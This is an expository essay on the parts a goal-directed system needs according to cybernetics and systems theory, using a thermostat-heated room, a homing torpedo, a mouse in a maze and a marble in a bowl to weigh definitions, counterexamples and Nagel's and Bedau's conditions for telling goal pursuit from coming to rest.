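# The Components a Goal-Directed System Needs: What Cybernetics and Systems Theory Have Shown

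## What is a goal-directed system, and what would make one of its parts necessary?

A goal-directed system tends to reach or keep some condition, called its goal, despite changes that would otherwise prevent it. A thermostat and a heater keep a room near 20 °C through a cold night. A homing torpedo reaches a ship that changes course to escape it. Calling the condition a goal doesn't imply that the system is conscious. Since the 1940s, researchers in cybernetics and systems theory have tried to explain such systems by listing the parts they need. The lists differ, and it is often unclear whether a part is included because someone proved that every such system needs it or because someone defined "goal-directed system" to require it.

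Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the field its modern name, from the Greek for "steersman", in a 1948 book. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) had already argued that machines and organisms show the same broad classes of behaviour, including purposeful behaviour. Andrew Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces that paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The device was unsuccessful, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between the current state and an intended one. Bechtel and Bich's *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* traces the engineering much further back, to Ktesibios of Alexandria, who in antiquity built a water clock that corrected its own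 flow. The cyberneticists' addition was to apply one scheme to steam-engine governors, animals and people.

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy founded general systems theory at about the same time, to find principles common to systems of every kind. *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 2001) describes cybernetics as the narrower study of systems that have goals and some form of control. The systems theorist Ackoff defines a system as any set of two or more elements in which every element is connected, directly or indirectly, to every other. *General Systems Theory and Its Mathematical Foundation* (Mesarovic, 1967) defines a system more abstractly, as a relation between sets. For a room, the sets might be the possible outside temperatures, heater outputs and room temperatures, and the system would be the combinations that can occur together. Neither definition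 mentions a goal, so a system must have some further property to be goal-directed.

### A heated room

Let $T$ be the temperature of a room in degrees Celsius, $T_{out}$ the temperature outside and $T^*$ the thermostat's setting. Suppose that the room's temperature changes at the rate

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -a(T - T_{out}) + k(T^* - T)$$

with $a = 0.1$ per hour, $k = 0.9$ per hour and $T^* = 20$ °C. The $a$ term is the leak through the walls: a room ten degrees warmer than the street loses one degree an hour. The $k$ term is the heater, which adds 0.9 degrees an hour for every degree by which the room falls short of 20 °C. (Many household thermostats only switch a boiler on and off. A heater that varies its output smoothly makes the arithmetic easier.)

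The room settles at the temperature where the heater supplies as much heat as the room leaks, $T = (aT_{out} + kT^*)/(a + k)$, which with these numbers is $18 + 0.1\,T_{out}$. That is 18 °C when it is 0 °C outside, and 17 °C when it is −10 °C outside. Without the $k$ term, the room would settle at the outside temperature and drop the full ten degrees. The heater cuts the effect of the cold snap to a tenth but never gets the room to 20 °C, because it gives heat only while the room is below that temperature. At 18 °C it supplies 1.8 degrees an hour, which equals the loss through the walls when it is 0 °C outside.

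In this example, the goal is a room at 20 °C, or at any temperature in some acceptable range. The thermostat and heater together are the controller, the part whose actions keep the outcome near the goal. The room is the controlled system, which engineers call the plant. A disturbance is any influence that would move the outcome away from the goal if nothing compensated for it, and here it is the fall in the outside temperature. Inside the controller, a thermometer is the sensor. The controller compares the thermometer's reading with the setting, and the setting minus the reading is the error. The heating element is the effector, which produces heat in response to the error.

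These parts form a loop, since the heater changes the temperature, which in turn affects the heater. Feedback means that a system's output returns as part of its input. In negative feedback, the measured error drives an action that reduces it. In positive feedback, a deviation produces more deviation, as when each new infection leads to others.

A heating system can also use feedforward, which is control that responds to a disturbance before it has affected the outcome. Heylighen and Joslyn imagine a sensor outside the building that starts the heating before the room has cooled. In our example, a heater that supplied $a(T^* - T_{out})$, or 2 degrees an hour when it is 0 °C outside and 3 at −10 °C, would hold the room at exactly 20 °C at both outside temperatures. But it could not correct for anything its sensor missed. If somebody left an oven on that added one degree an hour, the feedforward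 room would climb to 30 °C, while at 0 °C outside the feedback room would go from 18 °C to 19 °C.

The walls also help control the room's temperature. Heylighen and Joslyn call this buffering, the passive damping of disturbances, and they say that no thermostat could control a room without walls or without fuel. But how much the walls buffer is a matter of degree. If the room leaked heat nine times as fast, with $a = 0.9$, it would settle at 10 °C when it was freezing outside, so the thermostat would still have some control, though poor. Heylighen and Joslyn's diagram of a control system has no box for walls or fuel, although both seem as indispensable as much of what the diagram includes. They also warn that the boxes stand for functions, which may not match separate pieces of equipment. A "part" in this literature is a role, and one object may fill several.

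### What different authors list

Rosenblueth and colleagues judge an object by its outward behaviour, which they call purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a "final condition", in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event. The object must supply the energy for its own output, and signals from the goal must at some time direct what it does.

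In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) borrow a scheme of five sets of events from the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff. Their example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances *D* include the angle of the bird's flight, the wind and the light. The regulator *R*, or controller, is what goes on in the hunter's brain, and *S* is the rest of the system, the bird and the gun. *Z* is the set of all possible outcomes, and *G*, the good set, is the subset in which the shot hits.

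Mesarovic divides the goal into a function that scores performance, a tolerance to judge the score against, and a relation that determines whether the score is satisfactory. He then adds a decision-maker, a process for it to act on, and a set of uncertainties.

Gary Cziko, in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, gives the list closest to an engineer's drawing. He names a sensor, a comparator and an effector as the three "essential components" of a feedback-control system and illustrates them with a car's cruise control. Pangaro (2006), in *Feedback*, draws the same loop and also marks the goal, the environment and the disturbances. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, ask how goals could arise among chemical reactions, where there is no device like a thermostat. They list perturbations, actions and a goal.

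| Account | Goal | What acts | What it acts on | What interferes | What ties action to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues | a final condition relative to another object or event | the behaving object, with its own output energy | the surroundings | none listed | signals from the goal; negative feedback |
| Conant and Ashby | good set *G* within the outcomes *Z* | regulator *R* | rest of the system *S* | disturbances *D* | information about *D*, direct or through *S* |
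| Mesarovic | performance function, tolerance function, satisfaction relation | decision-maker | process | uncertainty set | the decision-maker's output must satisfy the goal |
| Sensor–comparator–effector scheme | reference value | effector | controlled variable in the environment | disturbances | sensor and comparator |
| Busseniers and colleagues | a stable, observable pattern | actions | none listed separately | perturbations | none listed separately |

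A gap in the table means only that the authors did not treat the part as a separate component. The entries in the "goal" column refer to different kinds of things. For Rosenblueth and colleagues, the goal is a state of affairs in the world, such as a torpedo hitting a ship. In the cruise control, it is an electrical signal inside the car that represents 65 miles per hour. Even if every goal-directed system needs a goal in the torpedo sense, it does not follow that every such system needs one in the cruise-control sense.

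### How a part gets onto the list

Some parts are necessary by definition. Modell, Cliff and colleagues (2015), in *A physiologist's view of homeostasis*, name five components that a regulatory system "must contain" to keep the body's internal environment steady: a sensor, a set point (the reference value), an error detector, a controller and effectors. They then use these components to test which variables the body regulates. Blood pressure counts as regulated because the arteries contain pressure sensors, but heart rate does not, because nothing in the body measures it directly. Under this test, nobody could discover a regulated variable without a sensor, because any variable without one would be classed as unregulated.

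No observation can refute a claim of this kind, but it can still be a bad definition if it excludes clear cases, admits absurd ones, or is so convenient that it hides the interesting question. Mesarovic thinks it matters less whether a definition is "correct" than whether people can examine it, compare it with others and change it when it fails their intuitive requirements. He adopts the goal-seeking description for technical reasons, to specify systems that are hard to specify through inputs and outputs alone, so he does not claim that every purposeful thing in nature contains the components on his list.

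A part is necessary by proof if it follows, under stated assumptions, from a definition that does not include it. In the heated room, for example, suppose the goal is exactly 20 °C and the weather stays at 0 °C or at −10 °C long enough for the room to settle. At 20 °C, the room loses 2 degrees an hour in the milder weather and 3 in the colder, so a heater with one fixed output cannot hold that temperature in both. The heater's output must therefore depend, directly or indirectly, on the weather, even though the definition of the goal does not include this dependence.

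The conclusion depends on the assumptions, though. If the goal allows any temperature from 15 to 25 °C, a heater with no thermostat, fixed at 2.5 degrees an hour, meets it, because the room settles at 25 °C in the milder weather and 15 °C in the colder. A critic of a proof can therefore look for a mistake in the derivation or, more often, for an assumption that fails in the cases people care about. A critic can also ask whether the conclusion has been overstated. For example, the proof about the heater shows that its output must depend on the weather, but not that it needs a thermometer on the outside wall.

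The third route is generalisation from known cases. Someone finds the same part in governors, thermostats and reflexes and concludes that it is always there. In a passage included in the American Society for Cybernetics' *Definitions of Cybernetics*, von Bertalanffy observes that a great variety of technical and living systems follow the feedback scheme. He describes cybernetics as the attempt to show that such mechanisms are the base of purposeful behaviour. One goal-directed system without feedback would refute the claim that all such systems use it, leaving only the weaker claim that most do, which would make feedback common but not necessary.

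Conant and Ashby use all three kinds of argument. They write that any concept of regulation "must include" a regulator, a regulated system and a set of possible outcomes, which is a definition. They defend Sommerhoff's scheme by saying that it has withstood twenty years of scrutiny and covers the great majority of accepted cases, which is a generalisation. They then offer a theorem that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates, which they claim makes model-making compulsory rather than optional. They also warn that "model" has so many meanings that one might make almost any assertion and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions".

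The dispute over set points in physiology shows why it matters whether a component is called necessary by definition or by generalisation from known systems. Modell and colleagues concede that in most cases nobody knows what cellular mechanism generates the set-point signal, and say only that certain systems behave as though there were one. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points*, from 2018, disputes set points for blood calcium and glucose, and describes the usual picture of homeostasis as an extrapolation from thermostats and cruise controls. Both substances are on Modell and colleagues' list of regulated variables. If the set point is called necessary by generalisation, and the 2018 paper is right, calcium and glucose are two counterexamples. If it is necessary by definition, the same finding means that the body does not regulate calcium or glucose homeostatically.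 Few physiologists would want to say that, because the body holds both within a narrow range.

None of these routes shows that a part is sufficient. A part is necessary if every goal-directed system has it, and sufficient if everything that has it is goal-directed. Modell and colleagues treat negative feedback as essential to homeostasis but point out that the muscle stretch reflex also uses it without keeping the internal environment constant. Even a full set of parts may not be enough. If the heater is wired backwards, so that it warms a room that is too hot and cools one that is too cold, every part is still present. But when it is 0 °C outside, a room that starts at 22 °C cools without limit, and one that starts at 23 °C heats without limit. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a milder failure, in which a light-seeking machine with poorly damped feedback overshoots by more and more until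 it misses its target.

Likewise, a part that one system needs may not be needed by every system. Breaking the thermometer ends this room's temperature control, but that shows only that this design relied on a thermometer. A single system that works without a part is enough to show that the part is dispensable. Cziko's cruise control cannot detect hills, headwinds or a trailer, yet it holds the car's speed, so a controller need not sense the disturbances themselves.

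### Why a counterexample often settles little

The cruise control works as a counterexample because nearly everyone in this literature accepts it as a control system. Other cases are harder, such as a small unheated room separated by a thin partition from a large hall kept at 20 °C. Heat crosses the partition at a rate proportional to the temperature difference between the hall and the room. If this heat warms the room by 0.9 °C per hour for each degree of difference, the room obeys the same equation as the heated one, with the hall's temperature in place of the thermostat's setting. It settles at 18 °C when it is 0 °C outside and at 17 °C when it is −10 °C, although it contains no thermometer, comparator or heater.

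People who agree on every physical fact about the little room can still disagree about whether it shows that a goal-directed system can do without a sensor. Anyone who goes by behaviour alone should say that it does. Anyone who thinks the room merely comes to rest, like a marble in a bowl, will say that it was never goal-directed. A defender of sensors could also argue that, since parts are roles, the partition might sense, compare and act all at once, because it passes more heat when the temperature difference is larger. This reply is weaker than the first, because if a bare wall counts as a sensor, it is hard to see what could lack one.

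Researchers across the field disagree about which systems are goal-directed. Rosenblueth and colleagues count the target-seeking torpedo as purposeful but exclude the clock, which runs in an orderly way but towards no particular final condition. Busseniers and colleagues exclude a leaf in the wind and a ball that rolls to the bottom of a pit, but include sailing, because a boat can zigzag against the wind. *A Matter of Time* (2026) distinguishes machines, whose goals come from a designer, from living organisations, whose most basic goal is their own continued existence. If this distinction holds, studying torpedoes or thermostats can reveal little about what an organism needs.

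This dispute is nearly as old as the field. The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that under the 1943 definition of behaviour, a static object "behaves" whenever things move around it. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in the 1943 paper.

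A counterexample to the claim that a part is necessary is convincing when both sides agreed that the system was goal-directed before asking what is inside it. It therefore helps to start with a definition that mentions as few parts as possible, such as "a system that tends to reach or keep some condition despite changes that would otherwise prevent it." This definition includes a goal (the condition) and disturbances (the changes), but not a sensor, a separate controller, a stored copy of the goal or a model of the surroundings. Anyone who calls one of those necessary has to prove it or account for the systems that seem to manage without it.

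## Must there be a goal, and whose goal is it?

If "goal" means only the condition that a system tends to reach or keep, every goal-directed system has one by definition. But authors have used the word for at least six kinds of thing, and some of them require more to exist than others.

A torpedo with a microphone on each side can steer towards the louder side until the sound levels match. Ships' propellers are noisy, so it usually ends up at a ship. In the table, an attractor is a state or pattern that a system settles into from many starting points.

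| What "goal" means | In the torpedo's case | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|
| an object to reach | the ship | a ship |
| a final condition | contact with the hull | nothing yet, since contact lies in the future and may never happen |
| a reference value | zero difference between the two sound levels | a physical quantity inside the torpedo |
| a set of acceptable states | any explosion close enough to sink the ship | a boundary between good and bad outcomes, which somebody has to draw |
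| an attractor | a course towards the noise | only the torpedo's tendency to return to that course |
| a measure of performance | the distance by which it misses, the smaller the better | a ranking of outcomes, none of which has to be final |

Whether a system meets its goal can depend on which of these meanings is used. The thermostat in the heated room has a reference value of 20 °C, but when it is 0 °C outside, the attractor is 18 °C. The room then meets its goal if the goal is any temperature from 15 to 25 °C, but never does if the goal is the reference value. If the goal is the attractor, the room can hardly fail, because an attractor is by definition where the system ends up.

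Now suppose that the ship tows a noisemaker on a long cable, and the torpedo blows up the noisemaker. The sound levels matched all the way in, so the torpedo succeeded by its reference value, but the people who fired it will call the shot a miss. In *Analysis of Purposive Systems*, the psychologist William Powers (1978) argues that a natural control system can organise itself only around the effects that its actions and other events have on its own inputs, because nothing else about those actions can matter to it. Effects in the outside world matter to an observer or a user. Powers was writing about natural systems, but the torpedo's microphones are likewise its only contact with the ship, so on this view the ship was the navy's goal, not the torpedo's.

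### The 1943 definition

Rosenblueth and colleagues took the goal to be a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation with something else. For a torpedo chasing a ship, that would be contact with the ship. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as aimed at such a condition.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" judges whether a machine is purposeful by the machine's own performance, whatever its designer or user had in mind. It calls the target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" but excludes the clock, even though the clock's designer had a purpose. It also excludes the gun, because people can fire a gun at random as well as for a definite purpose, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun works. The makers of a roulette wheel design it to have no purpose.

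This is hard to reconcile with "may be interpreted". If purpose depends on what an observer may say, an observer could say that the clock is aiming at noon. And if the torpedo is intrinsically purposeful, it shouldn't matter whether anybody interprets it that way. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw part of the problem. They admit that their definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but they keep the concept because they find it useful. Their defence starts from human action. A person who picks up a glass of water selects the purpose of drinking, and the muscles follow without separate commands, so Rosenblueth and colleagues call the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact". That may be true of people, but it doesn't identify the corresponding fact about a torpedo.

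### Taylor's objections and the reply

Taylor's criticism relied on the word "correlation", which the 1943 paper uses once and never defines. He therefore took it in the ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. Everything stands in some spatial relation to everything else, so a "final condition" becomes very easy to find. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a dissertation on purpose in biology, recounts two consequences that Taylor drew. A roulette wheel would become purposeful as soon as someone added a weight to it, and a clock would become purposeful if it happened to break down at midnight on 1 January.

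The journal *Philosophy of Science* printed the critique, a reply and a rejoinder together in October 1950. In the reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted the consequence about the roulette wheel. The 1943 scheme had required a purposeful object to supply its own energy. They now added a class of passive purposeful behaviour, which, as Nahas notes, includes both the weighted wheel and the compass needle. But they insisted that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act", without studying the structure of the acting object. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether the car is guided by a human driver or by mechanical sensors and controls.

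It may make no difference to predicting the car's path. But in the example, the goal is already given. A car behind a man on a road might be trying to hit him, to stay ten metres behind him, or to reach the town he is walking to. To find out which, an observer has to see what the car does when the man stops or turns off into a field.

Asking what would happen in other circumstances also shows that Taylor's two cases are not equally damaging. If someone had put the clock forward an hour that evening, it would have stopped at one o'clock, so its stopping at midnight was a coincidence. The weighted wheel tends to stop at the same place however hard anyone spins it. If we require a system to reach its condition from various starting points, we can therefore exclude the broken clock without referring to its internal mechanism. This requirement does not exclude the wheel or the compass, which are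 part of the equilibrium problem, the difficulty of excluding things that merely come to rest.

### Searching for something that does not exist

In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the problem of the missing goal-object. The 1943 definition makes the goal a relation to another object or event, and Rosenblueth and colleagues add that signals from the goal must at some time direct the behaviour. But people and animals sometimes look for things that aren't there. Nahas finds the same difficulty in the work of Ralph Barton Perry, a Harvard philosopher whose courses Wiener had taken as a student. Perry's example, from 1918, is a person hunting for a pin. The hunter isn't after any particular pin, and can keep hunting when there is none to find. In that case there is no pin for the hunter to be correlated with or receive signals from.

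The goal is easier to understand as a condition than as an object. The hunter's goal is to have a pin in hand, and a person can try to bring that about even if it never happens. The future doesn't have to act on the present, either. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* illustrates this with a search for mislaid car keys, in which past experience guides the search rather than the future event of finding them. This still leaves the question of what makes the hunt one for a pin rather than a needle if the condition never comes about.

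One answer is that the hunter would stop on finding a pin but carry on after finding a needle, which is true of the hunter even if the drawer never contains either. Perry makes a similar point when he compares finding the pin to a hypothetical key, related to the lock it would fit if the key existed. The same answer works for a torpedo in an empty sea, which is ship-seeking because it would steer towards a ship if there were one. It would also steer towards a noisemaker, so strictly it seeks noise.

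The answer fails for impossible goals. Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to square the circle with ruler and compass, which Ferdinand von Lindemann proved impossible in 1882. Since Hobbes could not have succeeded, it is no use asking what he would have done if he had. He announced several solutions, but he wanted a square equal in area to the circle, not a mistaken belief that he had one. It is hard to explain what he was doing without something in his head that represented the goal. Perry, too, ended up inferring a "propensity" inside the hunter, though Nahas complains that it was never clear what this was. Such cases are evidence that some goals need an internal representation, but they don't show that a torpedo's goal does.

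### Designer, observer or the system itself

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that the cyberneticians had confused serving a purpose with carrying one out. A knife serves the purpose of cutting onions, but the cook carries out that purpose. Nahas develops the objection by arguing that an artefact gets its purpose from a maker or user, who must already have purposes. A theory that takes torpedoes as its model of purpose therefore assumes what it is meant to explain. On this view, the original purposes belong to organisms, which act on their own account.

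What a thing is *for* seems to depend on what somebody wants. A torpedo is for sinking ships only because somebody wants ships sunk. But where a goal comes from may make no difference to the parts a system needs to pursue it. In the heated room, with $T^*$ at 20 °C, the temperature settles at 18 °C in freezing weather whether the tenant chose that setting, the factory did, or a child knocked the dial.

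A defender of intrinsic purpose can answer that an organism's goals are unlike a dial setting because the organism depends on them, most obviously when the goal is its own survival. The organism would then have its own standard of failure. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama hold that an action fails when it disrupts the coordination among the system's own goals and patterns of perceiving and acting. Their detailed case is the A-not-B error, in which an infant who has repeatedly found a toy in one place keeps reaching there after watching someone hide it in another. If they are right, the reach is a mistake by the infant's own standard, which no designer or onlooker has to supply. A thermostat can't have this kind of conflict because it has only one goal.

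In 1969 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask proposed extending the meaning of "goal" to cover systems that can discuss what they are trying to do. He distinguished a purpose *for* a system, which somebody outside assigns to it, from a purpose *in* the system. An observer has to assert or discover the goal of what he called a taciturn system, such as a thermostat. A language-oriented system, such as a person, can accept a goal on request and describe its own goals. An observer can then use what people say about their goals as evidence, but it is not decisive. *On Having a Goal*, a paper on how behavioural psychologists use the term, points out that someone can talk about walking to the city centre and never set off. It also asks what those psychologists should do with a goal such as world peace, which corresponds to nothing in anyone's past experience. For a goal like that, a person's words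 may be the best evidence available.

Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, gave the observer the deciding role. His dictum was that the purpose of a system is what it does. In a passage quoted by Quality Digest, he says that a good observer will infer the purpose from the system's actions and the state that results. On this view, there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do something it consistently fails to do. This is good advice for anyone studying an organisation whose mission statement may not match what it does. But as a definition of purpose, it has the awkward implication that no system can consistently fail at its own purpose.

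Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a patient whose actions usually fail to achieve their goal. The patient has damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, and tries to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth. The hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. Defining purpose as whatever a system does would wrongly make spilling water the patient's purpose. The example is also evidence against treating every goal as an attractor, since the hand does not settle at the mouth. Something other than the usual outcome must make drinking the goal.

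### Is the goal only in the description?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system, and another model might fit too. They are concerned with attempts to detect goals in AI systems, but most of their argument is about a mouse in a maze. They start from a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, under which the mouse is goal-directed towards cheese to the extent that its choices match what one would predict if it were maximising its chance of getting cheese.

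A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose that the mouse makes ten left-or-right choices and goes towards the cheese in nine of them. Compare the hypothesis that it heads for the cheese but slips a tenth of the time with the hypothesis that it turns at random:

$$\frac{P(\text{choices} \mid \text{heads for cheese})}{P(\text{choices} \mid \text{random})} = \frac{0.9^{9} \times 0.1}{0.5^{10}} \approx 40$$

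The choices are about 40 times as probable if the mouse is heading for the cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard have several objections to measures of this kind. Without the cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse that is searching hard looks the same as one that is wandering, which is Scheffler's problem again. Even with the cheese, the goal is unclear. It might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and one can keep adding details indefinitely. If there are two mice, each has to allow for what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

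Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside the system would get round these difficulties. A mouse that knows only that it is after something yellow may still be searching for cheese, so part of what makes cheese the goal lies outside the mouse. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, although they acknowledge that the type of classifier might be to blame. The inference is shaky in any case, because the weights determine what a network does. If the two groups of networks behave differently, the difference must be somewhere in their weights, even if it is hard to find.

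A realist can accept that observers choose which descriptions to try but deny that they decide which ones work. In the example, anyone who does the arithmetic gets 40. If someone instead says that the mouse is avoiding the cheese, with the same rate of slips, that description makes its choices about a million times less probable than if it turned at random. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a view of this sort in 1991. He argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. "It goes to the cheese" is such a description if the mouse keeps going there from new starting points and after the experimenter moves the cheese.

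This reply also resolves some of the ambiguity about which goal the mouse has. An experimenter can swap one piece of cheese for another, or feed the mouse first, and see whether it still comes. An empty maze provides little evidence of whether a mouse is searching for cheese or just wandering, but adding cheese would distinguish the two. If two descriptions predict the same result in every possible test, there may be no fact about which is correct, and a realist can accept that. A hill has no exact edge, but its existence doesn't depend on an observer. As for the two mice, Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that a failure to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent. They end by recommending that researchers treat goal-directedness as a phenomenon that comes before its role in explanation, which is closer to realism than their title suggests.

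Their argument does show that fitting a system's behaviour isn't enough to justify a goal description. "The stone is trying to stay where it is" predicts a stone's behaviour perfectly, but so does the simpler "the stone stays where it is". Since we can assign some goal to any system, a goal description has to predict something that a simpler description doesn't.

A goal, in the sense of the condition that a system tends to reach or keep, is part of a description of the system and not one of its components. An engineer can remove a torpedo's microphones, but not "contact with a ship". Whether the description is true depends on how the system behaves, including how it would behave in circumstances that never arise. "Every goal-directed system has a goal" is therefore true by definition and adds nothing to the list of parts. A reference value, by contrast, is a physical quantity that someone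 could remove, and a system might or might not need one.

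## What separates pursuing a goal from coming to rest?

A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl rolls down, swings back and forth a few times and stops at the bottom, even if someone flicks it on the way. It tends to reach a condition despite changes that would otherwise prevent it, yet almost nobody thinks the marble is pursuing a goal. This is the simplest form of the equilibrium problem. The marble has no sensor, controller, stored goal or model of the bowl, so if it counts as goal-directed, none of those parts can be necessary.

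Philosophers who took up the cybernetic idea looked for outward signs that identify goal-directed systems. In 1953, R. B. Braithwaite called behaviour plastic when an organism can attain the same goal in different circumstances, often through different chains of causes. Ernest Nagel paired plasticity with persistence. As Mark Bedau reports Nagel's definitions in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, behaviour is plastic with respect to a goal if the system can reach the goal by alternative paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to whatever threatens to keep it from the goal. Nagel's standard example is a mammal's blood, which stays about 90% water. In Bedau's simplified description, when the proportion drifts, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and the muscles adjust how fast they release it.

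The marble has both signs of goal-directedness. It reaches the bottom from any side of the bowl (plasticity), and it returns there after a flick (persistence). Its persistence follows from its plasticity. The marble's next movement depends only on its current position and velocity, so a flick just gives it a new start. If it reaches the bottom from every start, it will recover from every flick that leaves it in the bowl.

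A more technical test gives the same result. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) describes goal-directed behaviour as a narrowing of possibilities, as when a football that could be anywhere in the stadium ends up in the goal. The information about where the ball started can't vanish, so it has to pass to something outside the agent. The marble meets this requirement through friction, which turns its motion into a slight warming of the bowl and the air, and without which it would never stop.

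### The heated room without a thermostat

The unheated room that borrows its warmth from a hall at 20 °C raises the same problem, but one could suspect the hall's own heating of doing the controlling. So replace the hall with an insulated tank of water at 20 °C, large enough that its temperature barely changes. The room leaks heat to the street at the rate $a = 0.1$ per hour and exchanges heat with the tank at the rate $k = 0.9$ per hour:

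$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -a(T - T_{out}) - k(T - 20)$$

Since $-k(T - 20)$ is the same as $k(20 - T)$, this is exactly the equation of the room with the thermostat. Both rooms settle at 18 °C when it is 0 °C outside, and both respond in the same way to a cold snap or a hot oven. However long someone records the temperature, and however many windows they open along the way, the record can't show whether there is a controller. (The equation assumes that the heater can also cool. An ordinary radiator would give itself away in a heatwave, when the tank would go on cooling the room.)

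To find out, one has to check something besides the room's temperature, such as the tank. When it is 0 °C outside, the room takes enough heat from the water every hour to warm the room by 1.8 °C. If warming the tank by one degree takes 10,000 times as much heat as warming the room by one degree, the tank cools by about 0.03 °C a week. A boiler also uses up its oil, but the room stays at 18 °C until the oil runs out.

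With these numbers and freezing weather, the equation for either room simplifies to $dT/dt = -(T - 18)$. The temperature changes in proportion to its distance from a final state that the room has not reached yet. Ludwig von Bertalanffy included a class for this behaviour when he sorted kinds of finality in 1950. *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"* describes the class as covering events that can be treated "as if the present behaviour were dependent on that final state". A cooling cup of tea belongs in this class. Bertalanffy added a separate class when he took cybernetics into account, but the two rooms follow the same equation, so behaviour alone may not be enough to determine which class a system belongs in.

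### Six attempts to exclude the marble

Nagel knew that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium shows his two signs of goal-directedness. He therefore also required that the variables governing the system be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one can occur with any value of the others. Bedau finds it unclear which variables Nagel meant, and works through several readings and amendments, labeled S1 to S6.

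On the plainest reading (S1), at least two independent variables must govern the system. This excludes an ideal pendulum, because only gravity governs it. But it doesn't exclude a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature, or one that hangs from a balloon that rises and falls with the air pressure, so that the pull of gravity varies slightly. Temperature and air pressure can't be derived from gravity, so each of these pendulums has two independent variables, yet neither has a goal. Most real pendulums also meet the condition, because things like air resistance vary too.

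Bedau shows that requiring at least two variables to restore the system to its goal (S2) does not separate pursuing a goal from coming to rest. The requirement admits the blood, which the kidneys and the muscles both restore, and excludes the rubber pendulum, whose bob is returned only by gravity. But it also admits a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it, which does not pursue a goal even though gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back.

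Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the case of gravity and the magnet, which don't work together (S3). But it would also exclude the system that Nagel used as his example, because in Bedau's description the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the water in the blood. A physiologist might object that hormones coordinate the real organs. Still, two heaters in a room, each on its own thermostat, control the temperature without any coordination.

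Another option is to require that the disturbing forces be independent of the restoring ones (S4), but this would exclude the thermostat as well as the marble in a bowl. The further a push moves the marble up the side, the more strongly gravity pulls it back. Similarly, the thermostat supplies 1.8 degrees an hour when it is 0 °C outside and 2.7 when it is −10 °C. A controller whose actions were unrelated to the disturbances could cancel them only by chance.

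Nagel accepted this criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield and allowed an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about (S5). The thermostat, rather than a law of nature, ties a boiler's output to the weather, and disconnecting the thermostat breaks the tie. (Nagel's own example was the Watt governor, which steadies the speed of a steam engine.) But the marble's return also depends on an arrangement, because a pushed marble would roll away if the bowl were smashed.

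In the last proposal, Robert Van Gulick requires that the causal connection between disturbance and restoring force not be simple and direct (S6). Bedau responds with an absurd pendulum that hangs on a rubber band from the bob of another pendulum, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature, which determines the length of the rubber band. These connections are very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

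The table gives the cases that count against each condition.

| Condition | Sufficient? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| S1: two independent variables | no: rubber and balloon pendulums | no case against it, but nearly everything real meets it |
| S2: two independent restoring forces | no: magnetic pendulum | no: the heated room has only its heater |
| S3: coordinated restoring forces | no, though Bedau gives the cases in another paper | no: kidneys and muscles; two thermostats |
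| S4: disturbing forces independent of restoring forces | not tested | no: the heated room and most other control systems |
| S5: as S4, except for a balance the system creates | no: marble in an unbroken bowl | no case against it |
| S6: indirect causal connection | no: the absurd pendulum | doubtful: a float valve |

The examples of the heated room and the float valve go beyond Bedau's own argument. In a float valve, like the one in Ktesibios's water clock, rising water lifts a float that blocks the inlet. This connection between the water level and the inlet is about as direct as one can be, and historians treat the device as an early feedback controller.

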